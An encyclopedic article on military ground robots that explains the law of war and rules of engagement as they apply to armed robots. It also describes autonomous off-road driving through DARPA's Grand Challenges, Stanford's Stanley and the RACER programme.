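# Military ground robots: crossing terrain and using force within rules of engagement

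## Ground robots, the law of war and rules of engagement

A military ground robot, which most sources call an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a land vehicle with no one aboard. It usually runs on wheels or tracks and carries cameras, a link to its operator and a load, such as a stretcher, ammunition boxes, a mechanical arm or a machine gun. People disagree about how much independence the word "robot" implies. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) reserved the word for machines that sense, think and act, excluding anything that depends wholly on a human controller, such as a remote-controlled toy car. Soldiers and journalists also use it for vehicles that a distant human steers the whole way.

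Bomb disposal made these machines common. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. The war in Ukraine has widened their use. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, reports that Ukrainian units use ground robots to bring out the wounded, carry supplies forward, and lay and clear mines. Within 20 kilometres of the front, the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves, but a small, low, cheap vehicle is harder to spot than a truck. The operator survives if a shell destroys the robot, but each remotely steered robot still needs an operator, so the robots save lives more than manpower. Despite its title, the commentary predicts that support work will remain the robots' main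 contribution for the foreseeable future.

### Who drives and who fires

An army can automate a ground robot's driving and its weapon to different degrees. With the least automated driving, an operator watches video and steers the vehicle remotely. With more automation, the operator marks points on a map and the vehicle finds its way from one to the next. With the most automation, the vehicle receives only a destination and picks its own route.

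The weapon has a similar scale of autonomy. An operator may aim and fire it by remote control. Software may search the camera picture, mark a possible target and keep the gun on it, while a human "in the loop" approves each use of force. A human "on the loop" watches a weapon that picks targets and fires by itself, and can stop it. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, whether or not someone is watching.

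A ground robot's driving and its weapon can be automated to different degrees. A robot may drive itself across a field and then wait for a human to fire its weapon, or a human may steer it the whole way while software tracks the target. According to RAND, autonomy in Ukraine has so far tended to serve particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, and humans still do most of the driving.

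Land is harder for machines than open sky or open sea. An aircraft at height has a long view and little to run into. A ground robot meets ditches, rubble, mud, wire and trees within a few metres, and infantry can still climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop it. Walls, hills and vegetation block its view and its radio signal, which the enemy may also be jamming. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Autonomous driving requires a lot of computing. RAND compares the task with that of Waymo's driverless taxis, which have the advantage of traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings. Putting the computer on the robot adds cost and complexity, but putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on the radio link again. There are also civilians in the houses, on the roads and in the fields, and a camera mounted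 a metre off the ground may not show them until they are close.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs the use of force in armed conflict. Its fullest rules on choosing targets are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it. It does accept parts of the treaty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Those parts include Articles 57 and 58, on precautions, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*.

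Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A farmhouse can meet both conditions while a machine-gun crew is firing from it and stop meeting them once the crew has left. In case of doubt, Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian, and Article 52(3) presumes that a house, school or place of worship is not serving the enemy's military action.

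Recognising a uniform or a rifle is therefore not enough to establish that a person may be attacked. Under Article 44(3), fighters who cannot set themselves apart from civilians keep combatant status if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. An armed man in ordinary clothes may therefore be a combatant, a civilian who has joined the fighting, or a farmer guarding sheep. Article 41 prohibits attacking even a uniformed soldier who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

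The proportionality rule applies once the target itself is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander can obey the rule and still kill civilians whom no one had reason to expect, or break it and by luck kill none. The treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Two bystanders might not rule out a shot at a gun that is holding up a whole brigade, but might well rule out a shot at a lone sentry. A camera can help to count the bystanders, but the value of the gun as a target depends on the battle plan, which a camera cannot show.

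Article 57 turns these duties into steps, beginning with the requirement that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Even after the decision to attack, Article 57(2)(b) requires them to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The paragraph does not specify to whom this must become apparent. When a rifleman attacks, that person is clearly the rifleman, but with a robot it could be an operator watching a delayed picture or a commander somewhere else,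 or there may be no such person.

Most of these rules apply to the use of the weapon, because they govern attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) covers all military operations, so it also applies to an unarmed supply robot that drives itself down a village street. Long before any battle, Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

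### Rules of engagement

Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement rather than treaty text. These rules are a military's own orders on when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter, gives as an early example the order at Bunker Hill in 1775 not to shoot "until you see the whites of their eyes", which tied permission to fire to what the shooter could see. The chapter also states that rules of engagement are not themselves part of the law of war.

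In the United States, the secretary of defense approves standing rules of engagement, which date from 2005 and are largely secret. Commanders then adapt them to a region, a mission and a unit, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer quoted by Just Security, counted up to nine levels at which commanders add detail to the rules. Just Security compares these levels to Russian dolls, with the card in a soldier's pocket as the innermost. In other countries, national authorities issue the rules, and for some missions an international body such as the UN does. Because actual rules are nearly always secret, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public list from which any country can choose.

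Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but never looser, because they reflect policy and the needs of the mission as well as law. Cole and colleagues note that a commander may, for example, forbid any attack in which civilian harm is foreseeable, although the law would tolerate some, or may order troops to disable a target instead of destroying it. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules they receive but cannot let their forces exceed them. In the handbook's sample messages, a naval commander asks to enter another state's waters to disrupt smuggling, and headquarters refuses because the UN Secretary-General has diplomacy under way, which the commander could not have learned at the scene.

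Countries also differ on whether commanders may take actions that their rules of engagement don't mention. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander who finds no rule on an action has no authority for it beyond self-defence. Under the American standing rules, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. An officer in doubt can radio headquarters, but a programmer who writes such rules into software has to choose a default in advance.

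There is disagreement about how tight the policy restrictions in rules of engagement should be. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) recounts that on 2 March 2026, during the war against Iran, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) replied the same day that the rules must always accord with the laws of war, and said that Hegseth had already removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams whose job was to limit civilian harm. Gaston (2017) gives some support to the complaint about tight rules, finding that the narrow view of self-defence typical of European states can limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous threats, and quotes a British soldier on the higher risk of "guys going home in bodybags". Hegseth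 can relax the policy restrictions, but not the legal limits.

### Hostile acts, hostile intent and identification

The Sanremo handbook includes a model card for soldiers in an armed conflict. In paraphrase, its main instructions are:

- You may use force in self-defence at all times, against a hostile act or hostile intent directed at you, your unit or other people whom the order names.
- Before firing in self-defence, shout a warning if time and circumstances permit.
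- If you have to open fire in self-defence, fire only aimed shots, use no more force than the threat requires, and take all reasonable precautions not to injure anyone else.
- Within the stated area, you may attack the listed military objectives and declared hostile forces.
- Keep incidental harm to civilians to a minimum.
- Do not attack those who surrender.

The card is short because soldiers have to learn judgement in training. The *Operational Law Handbook* warns that no one has time to read the card in a crisis. American squads therefore rehearse with role players, who may begin with insults, go on to spitting and end with a knife or a gun, so that soldiers learn to recognise when deadly force becomes lawful.

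The card reflects two grounds for firing, status and conduct. Status applies once the proper authority has declared a force hostile. American troops may then engage its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or *hors de combat*. Troops may engage anyone else only for their conduct, which must show a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces, or against people or property they have orders to protect, and it includes force that impedes their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and troops judge it on all the facts they know at the time.

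Cole and colleagues hold that hostile intent requires both the capability and the intention to attack. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon, moving within range, passing on targeting information or ignoring a warning, but say that no checklist is conclusive. At checkpoints, American soldiers use signs, loudspeakers, barricades, lasers and warning shots to slow an approaching car, and the driver's response to each is a clue to intent. This is much harder on patrol or in a convoy, according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, because soldiers cannot prepare the area beforehand. A moving robot has the same difficulty.

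Self-defence is hard to apply to a robot because the machine has no life to defend. If someone throws a petrol bomb at a robot with no soldiers near it, this may well count as a hostile act under the American definition. In the Sanremo menu, deadly force to save property counts as self-defence only where the loss would put someone's life in imminent danger. Otherwise, the response depends on which of a separate group of rules the commander has issued, and these range from a ban on force to permission for deadly force. This could decide whether anyone on a peacekeeping patrol may shoot at all, but it rarely matters in open war against a declared enemy, because troops may attack that enemy anyway.

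Before attacking, troops must also establish what the target is, which soldiers call positive identification. One Sanremo rule requires visual identification, which can be made through binoculars, telescopes or periscopes. A stricter rule also requires a stated number or combination of other means, such as thermal imaging, electro-optical sensors and electronic "friend or foe" signals. A looser rule requires a stated number or combination of means from a list that includes sight as only one option. Because electro-optical sensors are listed separately from visual means, an operator who sees the target only on a screen would arguably fail to meet the first two rules. An army that sends out armed robots has to decide which sensors, and how many of them, must confirm a target's identity.

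Cole and colleagues provide an eleven-step checklist for planned attacks. A computer could handle some steps by looking up information, such as whether the target is on a no-strike list. Other steps repeat the treaty's open questions of whether destroying the target would offer a definite military advantage and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The last step permits the attack but requires those in charge to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change.

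### Where driving and judgement meet

Driving and lawful shooting are connected engineering problems, because where a robot stands affects almost every judgement above. Suppose a car approaches at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. If the robot is on a rise with a view of 300 metres of road, its operator has 20 seconds to look, give a warning and see whether the driver slows down. If the robot has stopped just short of a bend, with a view of 45 metres, the operator has three seconds, less any delay in the video. The same rules of engagement apply in both places, but at the bend the operator hardly has time to give the warnings that would reveal the driver's intent.

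A robot's position also affects its radio link, which it may lose in a gully or behind a building. If a human must approve each shot, the robot then cannot fire, which protects civilians but may leave nearby soldiers without the cover they counted on. If a human was only supervising, the robot may keep firing unless its designers have made it stop when the link fails. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* notes that American policy requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. They can hardly do that once they lose contact with the robot.

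An uncrewed vehicle also keeps its operator out of danger. The operator can hold fire, move the robot for a better look, or wait until the robot is shot at, whereas a frightened soldier might fire early. In 2008, Lin and colleagues hoped that robots free of fear and anger, and programmed with the law of war and the rules of engagement, would commit fewer crimes than human troops, though they conceded that the programming might be harder than it first appeared. Both kinds of restraint depend on the robot being able to reach a position with a better view.

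Jamming and broken ground give armies a strong reason to let robots drive themselves, because a robot that can steer without a link to its operator can still finish its journey or return. Commanders will then also want to know whether it may fire without that link. Governments debate this question at the UN as one of "meaningful human control".

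## The DARPA Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005: crossing a desert along a given route

In 2003, research vehicles that could steer themselves off road were often very slow, so the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organized a race. It offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles (229 km) of the Mojave Desert fastest, provided it took less than ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) links the race to Congress's goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The agency wanted average speeds of at least 15 to 20 mph (24 to 32 km/h), which it considered the minimum for military use.

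Two or three hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a disc with the route as a series of waypoints. Each waypoint had GPS coordinates, a speed limit, and the width of the corridor that the vehicle had to stay in. Once a vehicle had left the start, no one could steer or advise it, but officials drove behind it and could stop it by radio.

### The 2004 race

Fifteen teams qualified for the race on 13 March 2004, but two withdrew before the start and four vehicles never got clear of the starting area. One of the four locked its brakes, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. DARPA's official results for the other nine were:

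| Team | Miles covered | What stopped the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 7.4 | Veered off a mountain switchback and caught on a bank of earth |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Ran into an embankment and stuck there |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Could not get past a football-sized rock after officials had paused it |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Applied too little throttle to climb a steep hill |
| Team Caltech | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back |
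| TerraMax | 1.2 | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not go on |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and could not find it again in 90 minutes |
| Team CIMAR | 0.45 | Ran into wire and became tangled |
| Team ENSCO | 0.2 | Flipped over at its first right-angle turn |

The Red Team, from Carnegie Mellon University, relied heavily on preparation. It collected maps and aerial images of the region, and on race morning 14 people corrected a computer-drawn path through DARPA's 2,586 waypoints. Its vehicle Sandstorm, a converted Humvee, ran for 25 minutes at an average of more than 15 mph. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes the six problems that occurred during the run, including a harmless five-second pause.

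Sandstorm hit three fence posts, although its sensors had detected them. The planning software marked an obstacle where the laser's scan line crossed the path, which could be some way behind the real post, and it shifted the path too slowly. The third post was reinforced, and Sandstorm pushed against it for almost two minutes before the post fell. Later the vehicle hit a boulder because the path prepared that morning ran about a metre to the left of the middle of the road. The software had detected the road but could not steer the vehicle back to it, because the team had allowed a corridor only one metre wide there.

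At the final hairpin, a sharp angle in the prepared path caused a filter to discard the laser data. Sandstorm then steered by satellite position alone, cut the corner and dropped its left wheels over the edge. It spun its front wheels for 400 seconds, melting the rubber off the tyres, until the crew behind shut it down. The vehicle had classified the ground at the bend reasonably well from the discarded data. Urmson and colleagues concluded that it should have built a map from successive scans instead of reacting to one line of laser readings at a time.

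### The 2005 race

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles (212 km) of desert around Primm, Nevada. Of the 195 teams that applied, 23 reached the start. Five vehicles covered the full course, according to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), and all but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. The best of the other 18 covered 81 miles. The report lists each vehicle's distance but not what stopped these 18.

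Four of the five finished within ten hours. Officials halted the fifth, the large truck TerraMax, at sunset about 80 miles into the course, for the safety of the crew following it. It spent the night in the desert with its engine running and its computers in control, and finished the next day. Its average speed of 10.2 mph implies about 13 hours of driving.

Stanford University's vehicle, Stanley, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, at an average of 19.1 mph (31 km/h). DARPA's report gives 8 seconds instead of 58, evidently by mistake, since the Stanford team and the trade magazine report *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* both give 58. Sandstorm came second, 11 minutes and 42 seconds behind.

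DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the whole course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. The team tested for most of a year and measured progress by the average distance between failures that would have forced a human to take over. *Stanley*, the team's account of the vehicle (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), reports that this distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and that the vehicle drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without such a failure.

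### How Stanley found drivable ground

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg whose computers controlled the throttle, brakes and steering. Five laser range finders on the roof pointed forward and down at slightly different angles. Each swept a line across the ground ahead 75 times a second, measuring 181 distances per sweep at half-degree intervals.

Stanley's software could turn a laser's distance reading into a point in three-dimensional space only if it had the laser's position and direction at that moment. It therefore estimated the vehicle's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements according to how reliable each one is, updated this estimate 100 times a second from satellite positioning, motion sensors and the wheels' rotation.

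The software then divided the ground into a grid. It marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a threshold, initially 15 cm. It marked a cell as drivable if the cell had readings but no such pair, and as unknown if the cell had no readings.

On its own, this test detected many obstacles that did not exist. When the vehicle pitched or rolled on rough ground, its pose estimate could be off by a fraction of a degree. An error of half a degree moves a point 30 m away up or down by about 26 cm, well over the threshold. If only one of two scans of the same flat ground had this error, the software recorded a step in the road. On the team's test data, the test marked 12.6% of ground known to be drivable as obstacle, and a false obstacle could be large enough to force Stanley off the road. Thrun and colleagues note that a more accurate positioning system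 would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

They found that the error in height between two readings grew with the time between them, because the pose estimate drifted. They therefore treated the height difference as a normally distributed quantity whose variance increased in proportion to the elapsed time, and replaced the simple comparison with a probabilistic test:

p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

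Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the height threshold and α is a confidence threshold. A 20 cm step between two readings from the same moment is good evidence of a real edge, but the same step between readings taken further apart in time may just be drift.

The team then chose δ, α and the parameters describing the drift. A person drove the car over ground free of obstacles, and the software labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle. An algorithm adjusted one parameter at a time and kept each change that made the map agree better with these labels. On separate data, the obstacle test and this tuning together cut false obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002% of the drivable area.

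A program could achieve the same result by never reporting an obstacle, so the strips beside the road matter too. The share of these strips marked as obstacle fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%. It was well below 100% in both cases because most of the roadside was flat desert that a car could have driven on. These figures show that the correction did not make the software much less sensitive overall, but they do not show what proportion of real rocks it missed.

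The lasers could detect obstacles out to about 22 m, enough for 25 mph (40 km/h), but the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph to finish in time. Stanley therefore also used a colour camera to find drivable ground farther ahead. The software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 m away that the lasers had found drivable, located the same patch in the camera image, and used the colours of its pixels as examples of road. It then searched the rest of the image for areas of similar colour connected to that patch. Because the examples changed continually, the software could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second.

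The team used the camera only to set Stanley's speed, never to steer, because colour alone could wrongly rule out drivable ground, such as grass beside a paved road. If the camera showed no drivable corridor out to 40 m, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, which was slow enough to drive with the lasers alone. On mountain roads, the method recognised 88% of the drivable surface at 10 to 20 m but only 55% beyond 50 m. Even so, Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes to finish and might have lost to Sandstorm.

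The software chose a path ten times a second by comparing possible shifts to the left or right. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left DARPA's corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. Keeping to the middle was a simple precaution that worked well, because rocks, brush and fence posts on desert roads are mostly at the sides. The software treated unknown map cells as drivable so that Stanley would not swerve around puddles and gaps in the map.

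Stanley's software set the car's speed to the lowest of several limits. One came from DARPA's rules and the sharpness of the bends, and others from the slope and roughness of the ground. The team had found that the shock from a bump rises roughly in proportion to speed. When a jolt exceeded the permitted level, the software cut the speed in proportion and then raised it gradually as the ground stayed smooth. It learned the permitted shock and the rate of recovery from recordings of a human driver. Slowing down after a jolt protected the car on stretches with many ruts, but Stanley always hit the first one at full speed. In *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Stavens and Thrun (2012) used data from the race to train software to predict the shock from laser readings, so that the vehicle could slow down before reaching rough ground. The training used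 the shock later measured on the vehicle as the correct answer.

In the race, Stanley slowed for rough or steep ground over 18.1% of the distance and because of the camera over another 13.1%. Its stream of laser data also stalled 17 times, a fault that the tests had not revealed. The stalls lasted between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds and nearly always happened between miles 22 and 35. The readings then carried the wrong times, which put false obstacles back into the map. Stanley swerved noticeably four times, including once onto a bank beside the road, which happened to be drivable, and once on an open lake bed with nothing to avoid.

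### Stopping distance and ditches

A vehicle has to detect an obstacle while it still has room to stop. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a, it needs a distance of

v·t + v²/2a

With a delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², this comes to about 22 m at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 77 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. Urmson (2005) likewise concludes in *Navigation Regimes for Off-Road Autonomy* that where stopping distance limits a robot's speed, the required sensor range grows quadratically with speed.

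Whether a sensor can detect something at that range depends on how large it appears. A rock of height r at distance R fills an angle of about r/R, so at twice the distance it appears half as tall. A ditch, hole or drop, which engineers call a negative obstacle, shrinks much faster. From a sensor at height h, the line of sight to the ditch's near edge slopes down at an angle of about h/R. If the ditch is w metres wide, the line to its far edge slopes down at about h/(R + w). The ditch fills the difference:

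h/R − h/(R + w) = hw/(R(R + w))

These angles are in radians. At long range the bottom line is close to R², so at twice the distance the ditch appears only about a quarter as tall. For a sensor 2 m above the ground, the angles at the stopping distance are roughly:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Rock 0.5 m high | Ditch 1 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7 m | 4° | 2° |
| 10 m/s | 22 m | 1.3° | 0.23° |
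| 20 m/s | 77 m | 0.37° | 0.02° |

A sharper sensor would help only partly, because the near edge hides most of the ditch. The visible part of the far wall is about hw/R deep, which is 9 cm at 22 m and less than 3 cm at 77 m. At those distances a shallow rut and a deep trench look alike. A test like Stanley's, with its initial threshold of 15 cm, would not detect the far wall until the vehicle was about 13 m away. With the delay and braking assumed above, a vehicle can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 27 km/h or less. Stanley's practice of treating unknown cells as drivable would also be dangerous here, because the hidden part of a ditch returns no readings.

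*An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* (2021), by researchers at Mississippi State University and the US Army's engineering research centre, examined how well more modern laser scanners (lidar) detect a hole 1 m across and 0.6 m deep, large enough to immobilise a light military vehicle. The researchers' equations predicted that a scanner mounted 2 m up on the vehicle would detect the hole at less than 10 m, but in 175 simulated approaches it never did. From a drone flying 40 m up, the scanners detected the hole at 60 to 110 m, usually in about 90% of runs or more. The simulated ground was open and nearly flat, and trees could make detection from a drone harder. The vehicle would also depend on a link to the drone.

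Ditches remain difficult in 2026. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) presents a complete driving system but leaves negative obstacles, such as ditches, to future work because the sensors get so little information about them. Whether a vehicle can cross a ditch it has detected may depend on its speed. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), software that estimates this made a test vehicle accelerate and jump a ditch, but avoid a fence it could not have got through at any speed. When the researchers set the software to plan for a slow vehicle, the vehicle went around the ditch.

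### What the races left out

DARPA chose the 2005 course to resemble a military resupply run, and the finishers showed that driverless vehicles could cover a useful distance at a useful speed. DARPA supplied the route as 2,935 waypoints in a corridor between 3 and 30 m wide, so the vehicles did not have to find their own way across the desert. Much of the route followed dirt roads and tracks. In its report on the first race, DARPA had ranked types of autonomous driving by difficulty, with unimproved roads and closely spaced waypoints as the easiest, below driving with few waypoints or none.

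However, the waypoints alone were not enough. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent beside a sheer drop, Stanley drove an average of 66 cm right of the corridor's centre line because its sensors showed the road there. Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the centre line would have been fatal in many places.

Stanley's software identified obstacles by height, so it could not have distinguished tall grass from rocks, but the desert had little vegetation. Autoware, an open-source driving system, still had the same weakness in 2026. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of driving software on building sites, found that one set of laser thresholds marked uneven ground as obstacles, while another classified small rocks as ground. The Stanford team faced the same trade-off but had to resolve it for only one kind of desert.

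The course was also empty. DARPA closed the area to the teams beforehand, and when one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Stanley could not drive in traffic. Its laser map also had no category for people, so it would have represented a child standing in the road as an obstacle, just as it would a fence post. That may be enough to avoid a collision, but the duty of constant care towards civilians also requires some ability to predict where people will go. DARPA acknowledged that future military vehicles would have to work in cities and close to soldiers on foot, and that driving safely in all environments remained an unsolved problem.

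No one tried to stop the vehicles by laying mines, digging trenches or jamming satellite signals. Stanley could estimate its position without those signals for up to two minutes, using its wheels and motion sensors, but it slowed to 10 mph. In a test on a paved road, its estimated position was off by 1.7 m after 1.3 km without the signals, more than half the width of the narrowest corridor in the race. DARPA later set up the RACER programme for driving in places that may have no roads, maps or satellite signals.

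## RACER: driving off road without maps or satellite positioning

RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) was DARPA's 2021–2026 programme for driving off road without a prepared map or satellite signals. According to DARPA's summary page, *RACER*, the programme aimed to drive at least as fast as a human and to develop new algorithms rather than new vehicles or sensors. DARPA gave all the teams the same vehicle so that it could compare their software under similar conditions.

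In October 2021 DARPA picked three teams, from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington. Each received a Polaris RZR, a two-ton off-road buggy with computer-controllable throttle, brakes and steering. According to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022), each buggy carried laser scanners, radar, and stereo, colour and infrared cameras, and its sensors produced four terabytes of data an hour. DARPA also shared recordings from more than 500 km of terrain and paid two companies to build simulators in which the teams could test parts of their software without going into the field.

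RACER built on older DARPA programmes, including PerceptOR and its successor UPI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Rochester Push Limits of Off-Road Autonomy*. The university had tested Crusher, a six-wheeled robot, in extreme terrain. In PerceptOR, researchers fitted off-road vehicles with cameras and lasers for cross-country driving. Frey, Patel and colleagues (2024) write in *RoadRunner*, a paper from JPL and ETH Zurich, that PerceptOR's perception software failed to generalise to complex terrain because it relied mainly on hand-written rules. RACER's teams still turned sensor readings into a map and searched it for a path, but they replaced many of the rules with machine learning.

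### The field experiments

DARPA held eight field experiments. Its accounts, and one from JPL, give these figures:

| Experiment | Place and date | Distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fort Irwin, California, March–April 2022 | More than 40 runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph (32 km/h) |
| 2 | Camp Roberts, California, September 2022 | No figure | No figure |
| 3 | Fort Irwin, March 2023 | More than 55 runs of 4 to 11 miles, 246 miles in all | About 25 mph (40 km/h) |
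| 4 | Texas, late 2023 | More than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, over 150 miles in all | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| 5 | Fort Cavazos (now Fort Hood), Texas, 2024 | "Record", no figure | "Record", no figure |
| 8 | Fort Irwin, autumn 2025 | No figure | No figure |

*RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (DARPA, 2022) reports that the teams' biggest difficulty in the first experiment was identifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. The second experiment added larger hills, slippery slopes and longer-range planning, but DARPA published the announcement as that experiment began, and its later accounts give no results.

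The third experiment included the first runs with nobody aboard, while a safety operator watched from a vehicle behind. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course, an average of 10 mph (16 km/h). This was well below the top speed and about half of Stanley's average in 2005, but Stanley had a prepared route that mostly followed dirt roads.

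For the fourth experiment, DARPA took the University of Washington and JPL teams to 15 square miles of Texan scrub, slopes, ditches and creeks. The teams had never driven there, had no sensor recordings of the area and got no practice before the official runs. They could improve their software only during the experiment. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports equivalent results at night. The experiment also introduced a 12-ton tracked vehicle, 20 feet (6 m) long, about the size of the combat robots the Army was planning. It skids round by running its tracks at different speeds instead of turning front wheels like the buggy, so software that had learned to handle one vehicle could not simply drive the other. The tracked vehicle covered more than 30 miles, but only by following a route, which tested its controls more than its ability to find its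 own way.

JPL (2024) announced that the project set new speed and distance records at its fifth experiment, but did not give the figures. DARPA's closing account, *RACER's finish line* (2026), gives no distances or speeds for the last three experiments.

DARPA's accounts also omit how often a human had to take over. The agency evidently counted these interventions, since it set the teams a goal of reducing their rate in the second phase. DARPA has not published human drivers' times on the same courses either, so its figures do not show whether RACER reached its main goal.

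*Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the University of Washington team's tests of its own software on a hilly course of about 2 km, the same course in reverse, and a course of about 3 km with many ditches. The vehicle drove the 7 km in just over 20 minutes, an average of about 21 km/h, and the safety driver intervened once. The vehicle had slowed near the top of a steep hill because the software predicted that its wheels would leave the ground at the crest. It lacked the momentum and grip to get over, and the safety driver took over to protect the transmission belt.

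### Making a map from lasers and cameras

Without satellite signals, a vehicle has to estimate its movement from its own sensors. X-Racer, the JPL team's driving software, does this by matching successive laser scans and combining the result with data from motion sensors. As on Stanley, the estimated position drifts over time. The drift matters little for avoiding a rock 30 m ahead, because the vehicle measures the rock's position relative to itself, but it matters more for reaching a point several kilometres away.

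Fast off-road driving is easier with maps and satellite positioning. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes a light military vehicle that used a satellite and motion sensor to locate itself to within a few centimetres. The vehicle needed no camera or laser because the researchers had given it a three-dimensional model of the terrain and obstacles beforehand.

Frey and colleagues describe how X-Racer builds its own map as it drives. A neural network trained on hand-labelled images sorts the pixels from four cameras into classes such as trail, ground, vegetation, rock and sky. Three laser scanners measure the shape of the surroundings, and the software removes returns from dust. It then gives each laser point the label of the matching part of the camera image and adds the point to a 3D map of the space around the vehicle. The map is 100 m long, 100 m wide and 30 m high, and is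 divided into 37.5 million cubes, each 20 cm across. The software updates the cubes as new readings arrive.

The lasers measure distance accurately, but their points lie far apart at long range, and a bush is hard to distinguish from a boulder of the same shape in laser data. The cameras add colour and texture in fine detail, though software has to estimate the distance to each object they show.

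### Estimating the ground under vegetation

Software needs to estimate the height of both the ground and the plant tops at each spot to drive through tall grass instead of avoiding it, as Stanley would have. X-Racer starts with the lowest occupied cube in each column and applies rules about shape and labels to estimate the ground under vegetation. It also ignores parts of trees more than 2.5 m above the ground so the vehicle can drive under branches.

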